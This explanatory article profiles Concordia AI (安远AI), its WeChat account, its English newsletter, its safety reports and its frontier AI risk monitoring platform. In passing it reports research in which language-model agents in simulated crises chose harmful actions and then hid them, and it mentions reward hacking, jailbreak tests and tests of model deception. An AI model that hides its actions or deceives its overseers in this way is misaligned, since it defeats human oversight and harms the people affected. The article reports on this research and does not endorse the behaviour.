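# 安远AI on WeChat: Concordia AI's Chinese-language account on frontier AI safety

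## Who runs the account, and how does a WeChat public account work?

安远AI (Anyuan AI) is the Chinese name of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It concentrates on risks from the most capable AI systems, including loss of control, where humans can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The organisation also uses its Chinese name on WeChat, a messaging app from the Chinese company Tencent that most adults in mainland China use for chat, payments and news. Organisations and individuals can run public accounts (公众号, also translated "official accounts") on WeChat to send articles to followers. For readers abroad, Concordia AI writes an English newsletter on Substack called "AI Safety in China".

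### The organisation and its founder

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and runs it as chief executive. He described his path to founding it in *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He came to AI about ten years before the interview, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo drew him to AI governance. He went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in China, he worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia "around that time".

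Tse did not give a year for the founding. BAAI published its Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, so the founding was probably in 2019 or soon after, but this is only an inference from the order in which he described events.

The organisation was first called Concordia Consulting. The old name appears in GovAI's short profile, *Brian Tse*, and the new one in the first issue of the newsletter, from 2023. The profile also credits Tse with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and with advising AI authors on publishing in China. Before this work, he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor page on a Singapore government site. Kwan Yee Ng, another of the organisation's leaders, studied international relations and helped to write the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs,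 according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), Concordia AI's own survey of the field, calls the organisation a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. A social enterprise pursues a public purpose and earns at least part of its income by selling goods or services. Chinese law has no separate legal form for one. Charity-sector bodies and some city governments issue the certificates, and the holder may be an ordinary company or a registered non-profit. Zhou, Ng and Tse don't name the certifying body, so readers can learn the organisation's declared purpose from the label but very little about who owns it. Outsiders have used looser terms. In *Brian Tse*, the Bush China Foundation calls it a "Beijing-based startup", which is consistent with the survey's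 description if Concordia AI is legally a company.

### What it does, and who pays

In May 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse divided Concordia AI's work into three areas. The first is advice on AI safety and governance in China, which includes a position on an industry association's safety committee and a co-written report on responsibly open-sourcing foundation models (large models that others build on). The second is technical field-building, which means bringing more people and institutions into safety research. Their examples are a full-day forum at BAAI's 2023 conference and what they call China's first fellowship programme on AI safety and alignment. The third is international cooperation, which includes the newsletter and their attendance at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

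In the 2025 interview, Tse divided the work somewhat differently. He still included international dialogue, but the advisory work had become more official, with seats on national standard-setting committees and consultations for government bodies. In place of field-building, he listed direct work with AI companies and laboratories on their safety frameworks. His example was a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a large research laboratory. Field-building had not necessarily stopped, since the forums he listed under dialogue also serve that purpose, but the emphasis had moved from recruiting researchers towards influencing what developers and standards bodies do.

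Concordia AI also evaluates the safety of AI models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The notes that The Cognitive Revolution published with the interview list a preview of the platform and a technical report, with contributions from Concordia AI's staff, that covers more than 20 models and seven areas of risk. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records a quarterly report from the platform in May 2026 and a second version of it in July, launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI also advertised a job researching biological risk, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, with a November 2025 deadline. The notice asked for someone who would spend at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a delegation briefed OpenAI employees at the company's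 San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

Concordia AI has said little about its funding. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, described the organisation in 2023 as independent and "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". The May 2024 report repeated this almost word for word under the heading "Conflicts of interest". It added that Concordia AI had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of these dealings were related to the production of the report.

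That is the fullest public statement, and it is now two and a half years old. In the 2025 interview, Tse again called the organisation "independent" but did not discuss its income. The disclosure omits the companies' names, the sums they paid and their share of the budget, and it leaves open whether there are donors besides the clients. These gaps matter particularly when the organisation publishes judgements on how safe AI models are, because it also advises AI developers for a fee and readers would want to be able to assess that interest. The disclaimer about government concerns affiliation and funding, so it is consistent with the regular work alongside officials that Concordia AI openly reports.

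### Two words that English splits and Chinese does not

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, which can confuse readers who come to the account from English. Zhou, Ng and Tse define safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse. A model that helps someone develop a biological weapon is a safety problem. They define security as protecting the AI system itself from attack and compromise, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) is a security problem. Using crafted inputs to get a model past its safeguards can be both, because it is an attack on the system and may also harm the public.

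安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose each time. In April 2026, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its priority areas for the year. *AI Safety in China #26* uses "safety" for some of them ("agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails") and "security" for others ("AI data security" and a scheme for grading the security of AI applications). In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, ChinAI, another newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, writes "Safety/Security" in the title of a report from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Its own headline uses only "Safety". Zhou, Ng and Tse also write "Safety/Security" where the meaning is unclear. A Chinese headline containing 人工智能安全 may therefore introduce an article about data leaks or one about human extinction, so counting such headlines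 is a poor way to measure interest in extreme risks.

The 2024 report uses "frontier AI" to mean both highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It counts GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models but not GPT-3, and it excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a low-risk narrow system. It also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, to keep to non-military risks, and most security topics. GPT-3.5 was no longer a leading model by 2026, but the definition still works because it depends on generality and potential harm rather than a fixed level of performance.

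### How a public account works

Tencent opened the public-account platform in 2012. Individuals register with proof of identity, while companies, non-profits, media outlets and government offices register with a licence or equivalent papers and name a person to administer the account. Individuals can open only a publishing account, traditionally called a "subscription account" (订阅号), which can send followers one batch of up to eight articles a day. Organisations can choose a "service account" (服务号) instead, which suits firms that deal with customers and can send four batches a month. An account's profile shows the registered entity behind it.

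Followers of a subscription account find its new articles in a folder within their list of chats, where an algorithm strongly influences the order. Much of the reading starts when people forward an article to a friend, share it in a group chat of up to 500 members, or post it to Moments, the feed where they see their contacts' updates. This sharing may matter more to a specialist publisher than the size of its following, because one professor who sends an article to a group of colleagues can bring it readers who have never heard of the account. Much of an article's circulation is therefore private, and outsiders can't track it.

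WeChat shows the number of reads at the foot of each article, but displays any number above 100,000 as "100,000+". This cap would seldom affect a study of technical writing on AI, where other limits matter more. The count appears in the app but not in an ordinary web browser. Usually, only the account's operator can see its follower total. The read count also doesn't show who the readers are, whether ministry officials or undergraduates.

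WeChat accounts are also subject to Chinese content rules. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose duties, as Concordia AI summarises them, include content control, data security and privacy. Its provisions on public accounts, revised in 2021, require operators to register under their real identities, take responsibility for what they post, and credit the source of anything they republish. The platform must check accounts and act against violations, so in practice Tencent does most of the enforcement, and it can delete an article or suspend or close an account. Separate CAC rules, in force since 2017, require a licence for news services, including those that publish commentary on political, economic and diplomatic affairs. Many unlicensed accounts still discuss public policy, at a risk that depends on the subject and the timing. Since September 2025, publishers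 have also had to label AI-generated content.

This makes it harder to learn Concordia AI's views from its Chinese articles. If the account has nothing on a topic, the reason may be lack of interest, ordinary caution or a deletion, and readers often can't tell which.

Every WeChat article has a permanent web link that works in any browser, but Tencent tells outside search engines not to index these pages and often shows automated visitors a verification screen. For years the main exception was Sogou, a Chinese search engine that Tencent first invested in and later bought. In October 2021 WeChat articles briefly appeared in Google and Bing, which Tencent attributed to a technical loophole that it then closed. The list of an account's past articles opens only in the app. An outside search therefore finds mostly articles that another website has copied, cited or archived, and it may return few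 results even for an account that publishes often.

Such searches don't show when 安远AI started either. The May 2024 report already included a code that readers could scan in WeChat to follow the account.

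## What does the account publish, and how does it differ from the English newsletter?

Eight Chinese-language searches for articles by 安远AI found none. This doesn't suggest the account is inactive, because outside search engines cover little of WeChat. But the searches don't show what kinds of articles the account publishes, how often it publishes them, or how much of the text is translated.

Concordia AI describes the account very briefly. The last pages of *The State of AI Safety in China*, from May 2024, list a "WeChat official account" beside the newsletter and a site of translated expert articles, under an invitation to follow the organisation's work. The report is in English, so Concordia AI expected at least some of its English readers to use WeChat. The account may well carry AI news, translations, event notices and job adverts, but this is a guess based on the accounts of many other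 Chinese research organisations.

### The newsletter since 2023

In the first issue of its English newsletter, from 2023, Concordia AI said the newsletter would focus on China's part in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". It named three subjects: China's positions in international governance, its domestic rules, and its technical research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend).

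That issue reviewed about three months of developments. It opened with the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, where China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who advises the government, told the council that AI might cause human extinction. The issue also covered a speech by Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, who warned against losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a major Chinese technology company's chief executive publicly mentioning loss of control. The rest of the issue covered an unofficial draft of a national AI law, new rules on generative AI, and safety research from Alibaba and Peking University.

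Most items begin with background, followed by an account of what happened and the writers' own interpretation under the heading "Implications". Concordia AI wrote that Zhang's speech suggested government concern about extreme risks, but that it remained to be seen whether China, or any government, would act on them. It also wrote that the promise of Peking University's modified training method was unclear. Links marked "En" and "Ch" lead to English and Chinese versions of speeches and laws, and names appear in both Chinese characters and Latin letters, so a foreign researcher who reads some Chinese can find the originals quickly.

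Concordia AI planned to publish the newsletter about every two weeks, but issue 19 came out in April 2025, roughly 20 months after the first, an average of about one issue every five weeks. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) attributed the latest delay to the organisation's part in the AI Action Summit in Paris and to other research. It promised a return to monthly publication, but the next nine issues took about 17 months, ending with number 28 on 10 September 2026. The next three came out faster, at intervals of 13, 22 and 14 days, with number 31 published on 29 October.

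Issue 19 covered January to March 2025 and was much longer than usual. One item covered a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top officials, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely but neglected threat. Concordia AI pointed out that senior officials had rarely used the phrase for specific risks, and that its earlier use in finance had accompanied government action.

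The same issue reported that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had endorsed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their systems and allow more outside oversight. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry, but noted that the commitments were not binding. Concordia AI was more doubtful about the China AI Safety & Development Association, a new network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presented itself in Paris as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association claimed government backing, but no government representative had publicly endorsed it, and its mandate inside China was unclear.

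Most of the papers covered in the technical pages of issue 19 are in English, so foreign readers could find them on their own. The newsletter mainly helps by selecting papers, and it also explains who is behind them. *Nuclear Deployed*, for example, ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading language models acting as agents in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them, and those with stronger reasoning often did worse. Concordia AI added that one of the senior authors was a vice dean at Tsinghua University and that Turing Award winner Andrew Yao led both Chinese institutions involved.

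Concordia AI was still using the numbered round-up in late 2025, when *AI Safety in China #23* covered a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump and a new clause on AI in China's Cybersecurity Law. By 2026 the round-up had become one of several formats. Concordia AI now sorts the site into regular briefs, analysis, its own work and safety evaluations. It published 12 pieces between 22 May and 29 October 2026. Four were numbered briefs, and five dealt wholly or partly with Concordia AI's own reports, events and testing. The other three were a special edition on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and longer analyses of a new AI dialogue between China and the United States and of whether Chinese companies can safely release their best models openly.

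The bylines also changed, from "written by Concordia AI" in the first issue to Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, or Wagner alone, in the briefs and analyses of 2026. Four of the five pieces about the organisation's own activities, including the articles that present its test results, have no named author.

### Do the two channels run in opposite directions?

All this fits the idea that the newsletter reports Chinese developments to foreign readers, but it does not show that the account brings foreign work to Chinese readers. The newsletter's round-ups include foreign events, but usually because Chinese officials or companies took part in them.

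Concordia AI also translates Chinese work into English. In 2023 it announced a website, Chinese Perspectives on AI, with English versions of writings on AI risk by Zeng Yi and other leading Chinese thinkers, and promised to add to it from time to time. It also led the English translation of the draft AI law for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The draft, written by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a government permit for risky AI products on a "negative list". Applicants would have to show that they could prevent loss of control.

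The other half of the idea, that the account brings foreign work to Chinese readers, is a guess. Concordia AI does bring foreign work to China by other routes, such as forums with foreign speakers, but it could do so without using WeChat. Its English publications carry foreign views as well as Chinese ones. Concordia AI (2024) told foreign readers about its Shanghai forum, which included experts from around the world, and in August 2026 it published a similar piece with the views of Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, an American scholar of science policy. Some of the organisation's largest projects are aimed at both Chinese and foreign audiences.

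### One report under two titles

The *State of AI Safety in China* reports at first seem to be written only for readers outside China. Concordia AI published the first in October 2023, just before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Brian Tse handed it to other participants. Its staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. An update followed in May 2024, and the 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive companion website.

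The 2024 edition has 107 slides and rests partly on Concordia AI's database of papers on frontier model safety, from April 2023 to May 2024, to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Concordia AI counted about six papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the last six. To find the leading research groups, the compilers looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these authors usually guide the work. They listed any group with at least one researcher in that position on three or more papers. The list had 11 groups, down from 13 in the 2023 edition, although interest in the field was growing. The compilers had used much stricter criteria, dropped five groups, merged two and added four.

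The database leaves out safety papers on smaller models. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that this is partly why interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, looks so scarce in China. Much of that research uses small models.

Fxbaogao (发现报告), a Chinese online library of industry and research reports, lists *State of AI Safety in China* by Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) under the title 中国人工智能安全全景报告 and names 安远AI as the publisher. The listing is a third party's copy, not a post from the WeChat account. Only the title differs from the English version, since the text is in English in both places.

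The Chinese title, roughly "panoramic report on AI safety in China", suggests a broader scope than the English one. 安全 also means security, so someone who saw only the Chinese title might expect chapters on data security or model theft, which Zhou, Ng and Tse leave out. The comparison is weak evidence, since the library may have supplied the Chinese title.

The treatment of Chinese developers is more telling, because readers of the English text in China get the same criticism as readers abroad. Shanghai AI Lab said it had used a new training method to reduce reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people grade it. Zhou, Ng and Tse replied that the laboratory had not explained how it measured success and had not tested the model on safety benchmarks. They found that Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, understood safety mainly as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content, and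 that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures. Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large-model team worked on ethics, but Zhou, Ng and Tse considered this hard to verify.

Despite such criticism, Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they published fourteen months later alongside the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The Framework draws on practice abroad, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, so foreign ideas reached the lab through a joint document, whatever the WeChat account was publishing at the time. The Framework also met a need, because none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, as AI Frontiers noted.

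The Framework divides models into zones using two kinds of threshold. "Yellow lines" are early warnings, and "red lines" mark unacceptable risks. Below the yellow line, a model is in the green zone, and the developer can deploy it as usual while continuing to monitor it. Beyond the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment, and beyond the red line it should suspend development, deployment or both. This approach reflects what Shanghai AI Lab calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should rise in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The partners tested recent models in 2025 and placed all of them in the green or yellow zones. Their tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that runs without human control.

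### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

The monitoring platform fits the idea of two opposite directions least well, because Concordia AI uses it to compare Chinese and foreign models on the same tests. The organisation introduced it to English readers in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a LessWrong post about the first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform then tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas of risk. Concordia AI called it the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

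Each model receives a Capability Score for potentially dangerous skills and a Safety Score for safeguards such as refusing harmful requests. The Risk Index combines the two, so a very capable model with weak safeguards ranks as high risk. For each area, the table shows how much the highest index rose over the year before the report, along with one of the area's test results.

| Area of risk | Rise in the highest Risk Index | Example of a result |
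|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 31% | Best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological | 38% | On one test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Chemical | 17% | On a similar test, 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | Four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

The percentages in the middle column describe a "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model has reached so far. This figure cannot fall, and a single badly protected model can raise it. It measures how dangerous the worst available model is, which matters a good deal for misuse because an attacker can choose which model to use, but it is a poor guide to the typical model.

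Other results don't depend on one outlier. Models that reason at length before they answer were far more capable than the rest but about equally safe. On a test with 31 methods of jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards), only 40% of models scored above 80. In biology, four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, while the best model at reading DNA and protein sequences scored 71.5, against 79 for humans. The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Concordia AI treats a low honesty score as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, but such a score is far from showing that people can no longer stop a system.

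The English post reports mixed results for Chinese developers. Cyber, biological and chemical risk rose early and then declined for DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's models) and MiniMax. Biological risk rose steeply for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models. Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while Grok, another American family, had a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* therefore doesn't simply rank American models above Chinese ones. Because Tencent owns WeChat, the finding about Hunyuan would be the first thing to look for in a Chinese version of the announcement on the account.

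These numbers are now more than a year old. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. The improvement in safeguards is a clear change from 2025, when most models had inadequate biological safeguards. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and the English post about it appeared on 12 August. The main findings were that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That rise is far larger than the 17% to 50% in the first report, but the new version may use different tests and scoring, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

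## Who reads the account in China, and does it influence them?

There is some indirect evidence about whom Concordia AI writes for, almost none about who reads the account, and none that the account has changed anyone's decisions. Concordia AI might write for officials but reach mainly students, and its articles might not change the decisions of the officials who do read them.

### Intended readers

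The 2024 report doesn't describe the account's audience. The best clue is how the organisation recruited people in its early years. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, the online writer jskatt asked whether there was a Mandarin equivalent of a well-known English course on AI safety. In about 2022, a research analyst at Concordia replied that the organisation had recently finished the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, Max Tegmark and Rohin Shah. To advertise the series, Concordia translated "a bunch of" English alignment works into Chinese.

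Concordia AI has brought foreign writing to Chinese readers at least once, to attract people who might work on alignment. The analyst thought that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability instead of questions closer to alignment, such as how to specify a system's goals. The intended audience therefore probably included established researchers as well as students.

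The analyst didn't say where the translations appeared. WeChat is an obvious candidate, but Concordia AI also has a page on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where scholars and technologists are quite active, according to ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*. The organisation later shifted its focus towards developers and standards bodies, and the account may have done the same, though no article confirms this.

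### Actual readers

Searches found no follower total or read count for the account, and no Chinese university, company, think tank or official body that had reposted or cited it. If Concordia AI has published a follower total, it is most likely in its annual reviews.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, recommends about fifteen WeChat accounts in its guide to following AI in China. For policy analysis, it lists CAICT (the industry ministry's institute) and the in-house institutes of Alibaba and Tencent. The guide doesn't include 安远AI, but this is weak evidence of a low profile, because the guide is for foreigners who follow the whole industry, and its editors describe it as unfinished and ask for suggestions. They could have missed a specialist account that is well known among Chinese alignment researchers.

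*The State of AI Safety in China* reported in May 2024 that the newsletter had over 700 subscribers, from AI labs, governments, think tanks and media publications. A copy of Concordia AI's Substack page from 30 April 2026 shows "Over 1,000 subscribers". Both numbers are minimums, so they show growth but not its exact size. They also cover people who read about China in English, so they don't measure the Chinese audience. They suggest that a follower total for the account would be hard to interpret without knowing who the followers were, since a list of 700 can include government staff and a much longer one might not.

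Journalists can ask Concordia AI for its opinion directly. In July 2026 Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, quoted Brian Tse on the growing Chinese discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It quoted him as an expert and did not cite the account.

### Direct contact with researchers and officials

Concordia AI meets many of the account's likely readers in person, including through its fellowship and at its June 2023 forum at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference. In December 2023 it chaired the frontier AI safety session at a forum organised by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Concordia AI considered this forum arguably China's most significant conference on AI governance.

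China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, also chose Concordia AI as deputy chief expert of its AI Safety Governance Committee, an advisory post. It is unclear how much influence the post carries. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that committees of this kind focused mainly on content and data security rather than frontier risks.

The largest events are the forums at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the July 2024 forum and said the city would explore testing for large models and support safety researchers. Concordia AI's staff moderated the panels. On one panel, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University agreed with Dawn Song of Berkeley that existing alignment techniques could not ensure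 that models were safe. Concordia AI put the recordings on YouTube, which mainland China blocks. Chinese researchers who missed the event would have needed another source, such as a Chinese summary on the account, but it is unknown whether the account published one.

Concordia AI held another forum in 2025. The July 2026 forum covered open-weight models, self-improving AI, and global governance. Its speakers included Yoshua Bengio and UN official Amandeep Singh Gill. Xi Jinping attended the wider conference for the first time that year, as Concordia AI told its English readers.

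Several speakers at these forums are close to government. *AI Safety in China #26* names the leaders of a group that works on AI safety standards, two of whom spoke at the forums in 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the official roles of Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.

| Person | Position | Contact with Concordia AI |
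|---|---|---|
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Lab and chair of the standards group | Spoke at the 2024 and 2026 forums; his laboratory co-wrote the risk management framework |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua professor and adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Spoke at the 2024 and 2026 forums |
| Wei Kai | Head of CAICT's AI institute and a vice-chair of the standards group | Spoke at the 2024 forum |
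| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory; briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018 | Spoke at the 2024 forum |
| Zeng Yi | Member of a national committee on AI governance | Spoke at the 2024 forum; Concordia AI published his writings in English |

Tse also works with some of them abroad. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him on the steering committee of an international report on AI safety, alongside Xue, Zhou and Andrew Yao. The members contributed as individuals.

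These contacts make it very hard to isolate any influence the account has. Suppose Wei's institute began to test models for loss of control. He might have read about the subject on the account, but he might equally have heard the argument at a forum, read the English research, or received an instruction from the ministry. Younger researchers also present a selection problem, because those who follow an AI safety account are likely to have been interested already. Good evidence would be an official document that cites one of the account's articles, or interviews in which readers name an article that changed their work.

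The Chinese companies' safety commitments of December 2024 show how hard it is to trace the account's influence. The industry alliance that released them had given Concordia AI its advisory committee seat. No source credits Concordia AI with any of the text, and if it did contribute, that seat would be a more likely route than a WeChat article.

### Was field-building the wrong approach?

In 2023 a critic living in China argued in an online debate that more than five years of work by various people had failed to build a visible AI safety field there. The critic said the Chinese forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates and people outside the country, who wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. The critic also said 安远 was the only significant AI safety group and did only field-building.

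The critic thought that appeals to altruism put colleagues off, rather than the subject of AI risk. Colleagues found the risk interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well to work on it, but they thought appeals to change the world were naive. The critic therefore thought that offering a researcher with a doctorate a salary of $50,000 to $100,000 would earn the subject more respect than speeches would. The critic guessed that ten new graduates doing technical alignment in Shanghai would do more to build a field than ten expatriates doing "field building" in Beijing.

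If this is right, an account that mainly translated Western arguments would persuade few Chinese engineers. But the critic did not assess the account's articles and, as one reply complained, offered almost no evidence beyond personal impressions. Concordia AI counted 13 safety-relevant research groups in October 2023, which also fits poorly with the claim that only one group in China did technical alignment work, although the critic may have used a narrower definition. Most of the groups on the 2024 list were at universities, where research is a paid job. This is consistent with the critic's main point.

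Another reply came from someone who had left China in 2015 and thought the critic had made a large and varied country sound uniform. The magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* (三联生活周刊) had interviewed this person about AI safety. The interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat, the highest figure the app displays. All the comments were positive, and a few readers got in touch to express interest. This is good evidence that AI safety can attract a large Chinese readership, but much weaker evidence about 安远AI, because a national magazine already has its own audience. The positive comments are also weak evidence, since WeChat publishers can choose which ones to display.

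A March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, also suggests that the idea was familiar to the public. Sixty-three percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. *The State of AI Safety in China* warns that the sample was unrepresentative, with over two-thirds of respondents under 35, and that it was unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

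Concordia AI's monitoring platform and its work with Shanghai AI Lab have made part of the criticism outdated. AI Frontiers called the joint work a significant step forward for risk evaluation in China, which had paid limited attention to dangers such as strategic deception. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so the work is technical but relies partly on Western methods.

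The change doesn't fully answer the critic, who wanted China to pay people to solve alignment, because evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without making it safer. But it could matter a good deal for the account, because test results for Qwen or DeepSeek are useful to a Chinese engineer who has no interest in altruism or Western philosophy.

### How frontier risk reached officials

In their study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Singer and colleagues traced the origins of the China AI Safety & Development Association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. They found that the main actors were a small group of well-connected experts, many at Tsinghua. Academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and these academics had unusually good access. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister,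 and Xi had sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work.

Technical experts were worried about catastrophic risk by the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body under Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Chinese scientists then signed international statements on extinction risk, and China took part in the Bletchley summit in 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Those announcements prompted some of the Chinese experts to seek a counterpart. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to Tegmark. A month later the party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The association debuted in Paris in February 2025. That April the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of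 "unprecedented risks and challenges".

Singer and colleagues think the group may be influencing China's leaders, but they believe the government supports the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Influence is therefore hard to prove, even for people with this much access.

Experts also reached officials through party newspapers and private meetings. In late 2023 Gao wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department, warning that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. He had not needed a Chinese digest to learn about the foreign debate. According to the Concordia analyst who replied to jskatt, he and Huang Tiejun had published an article in 2021 on the risks of human-level AI that drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 Shanghai conference reports that Geoffrey Hinton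 discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, and that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned about loss of control. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator was itself describing loss of control as a risk.

Singer and colleagues mention Concordia AI only briefly in the Carnegie study. They note Kwan Yee Ng's part in the International AI Safety Report and say that the organisation began to convene safety discussions in China. They don't credit it with creating the association or mention its WeChat account. This omission doesn't show that officials ignore the account, because interviews about an institution's origins would tend to bring up meetings and people rather than what officials read on their phones. But the experts in the study had direct access to officials and to the foreign debate, so they would have had little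 need for the WeChat account.
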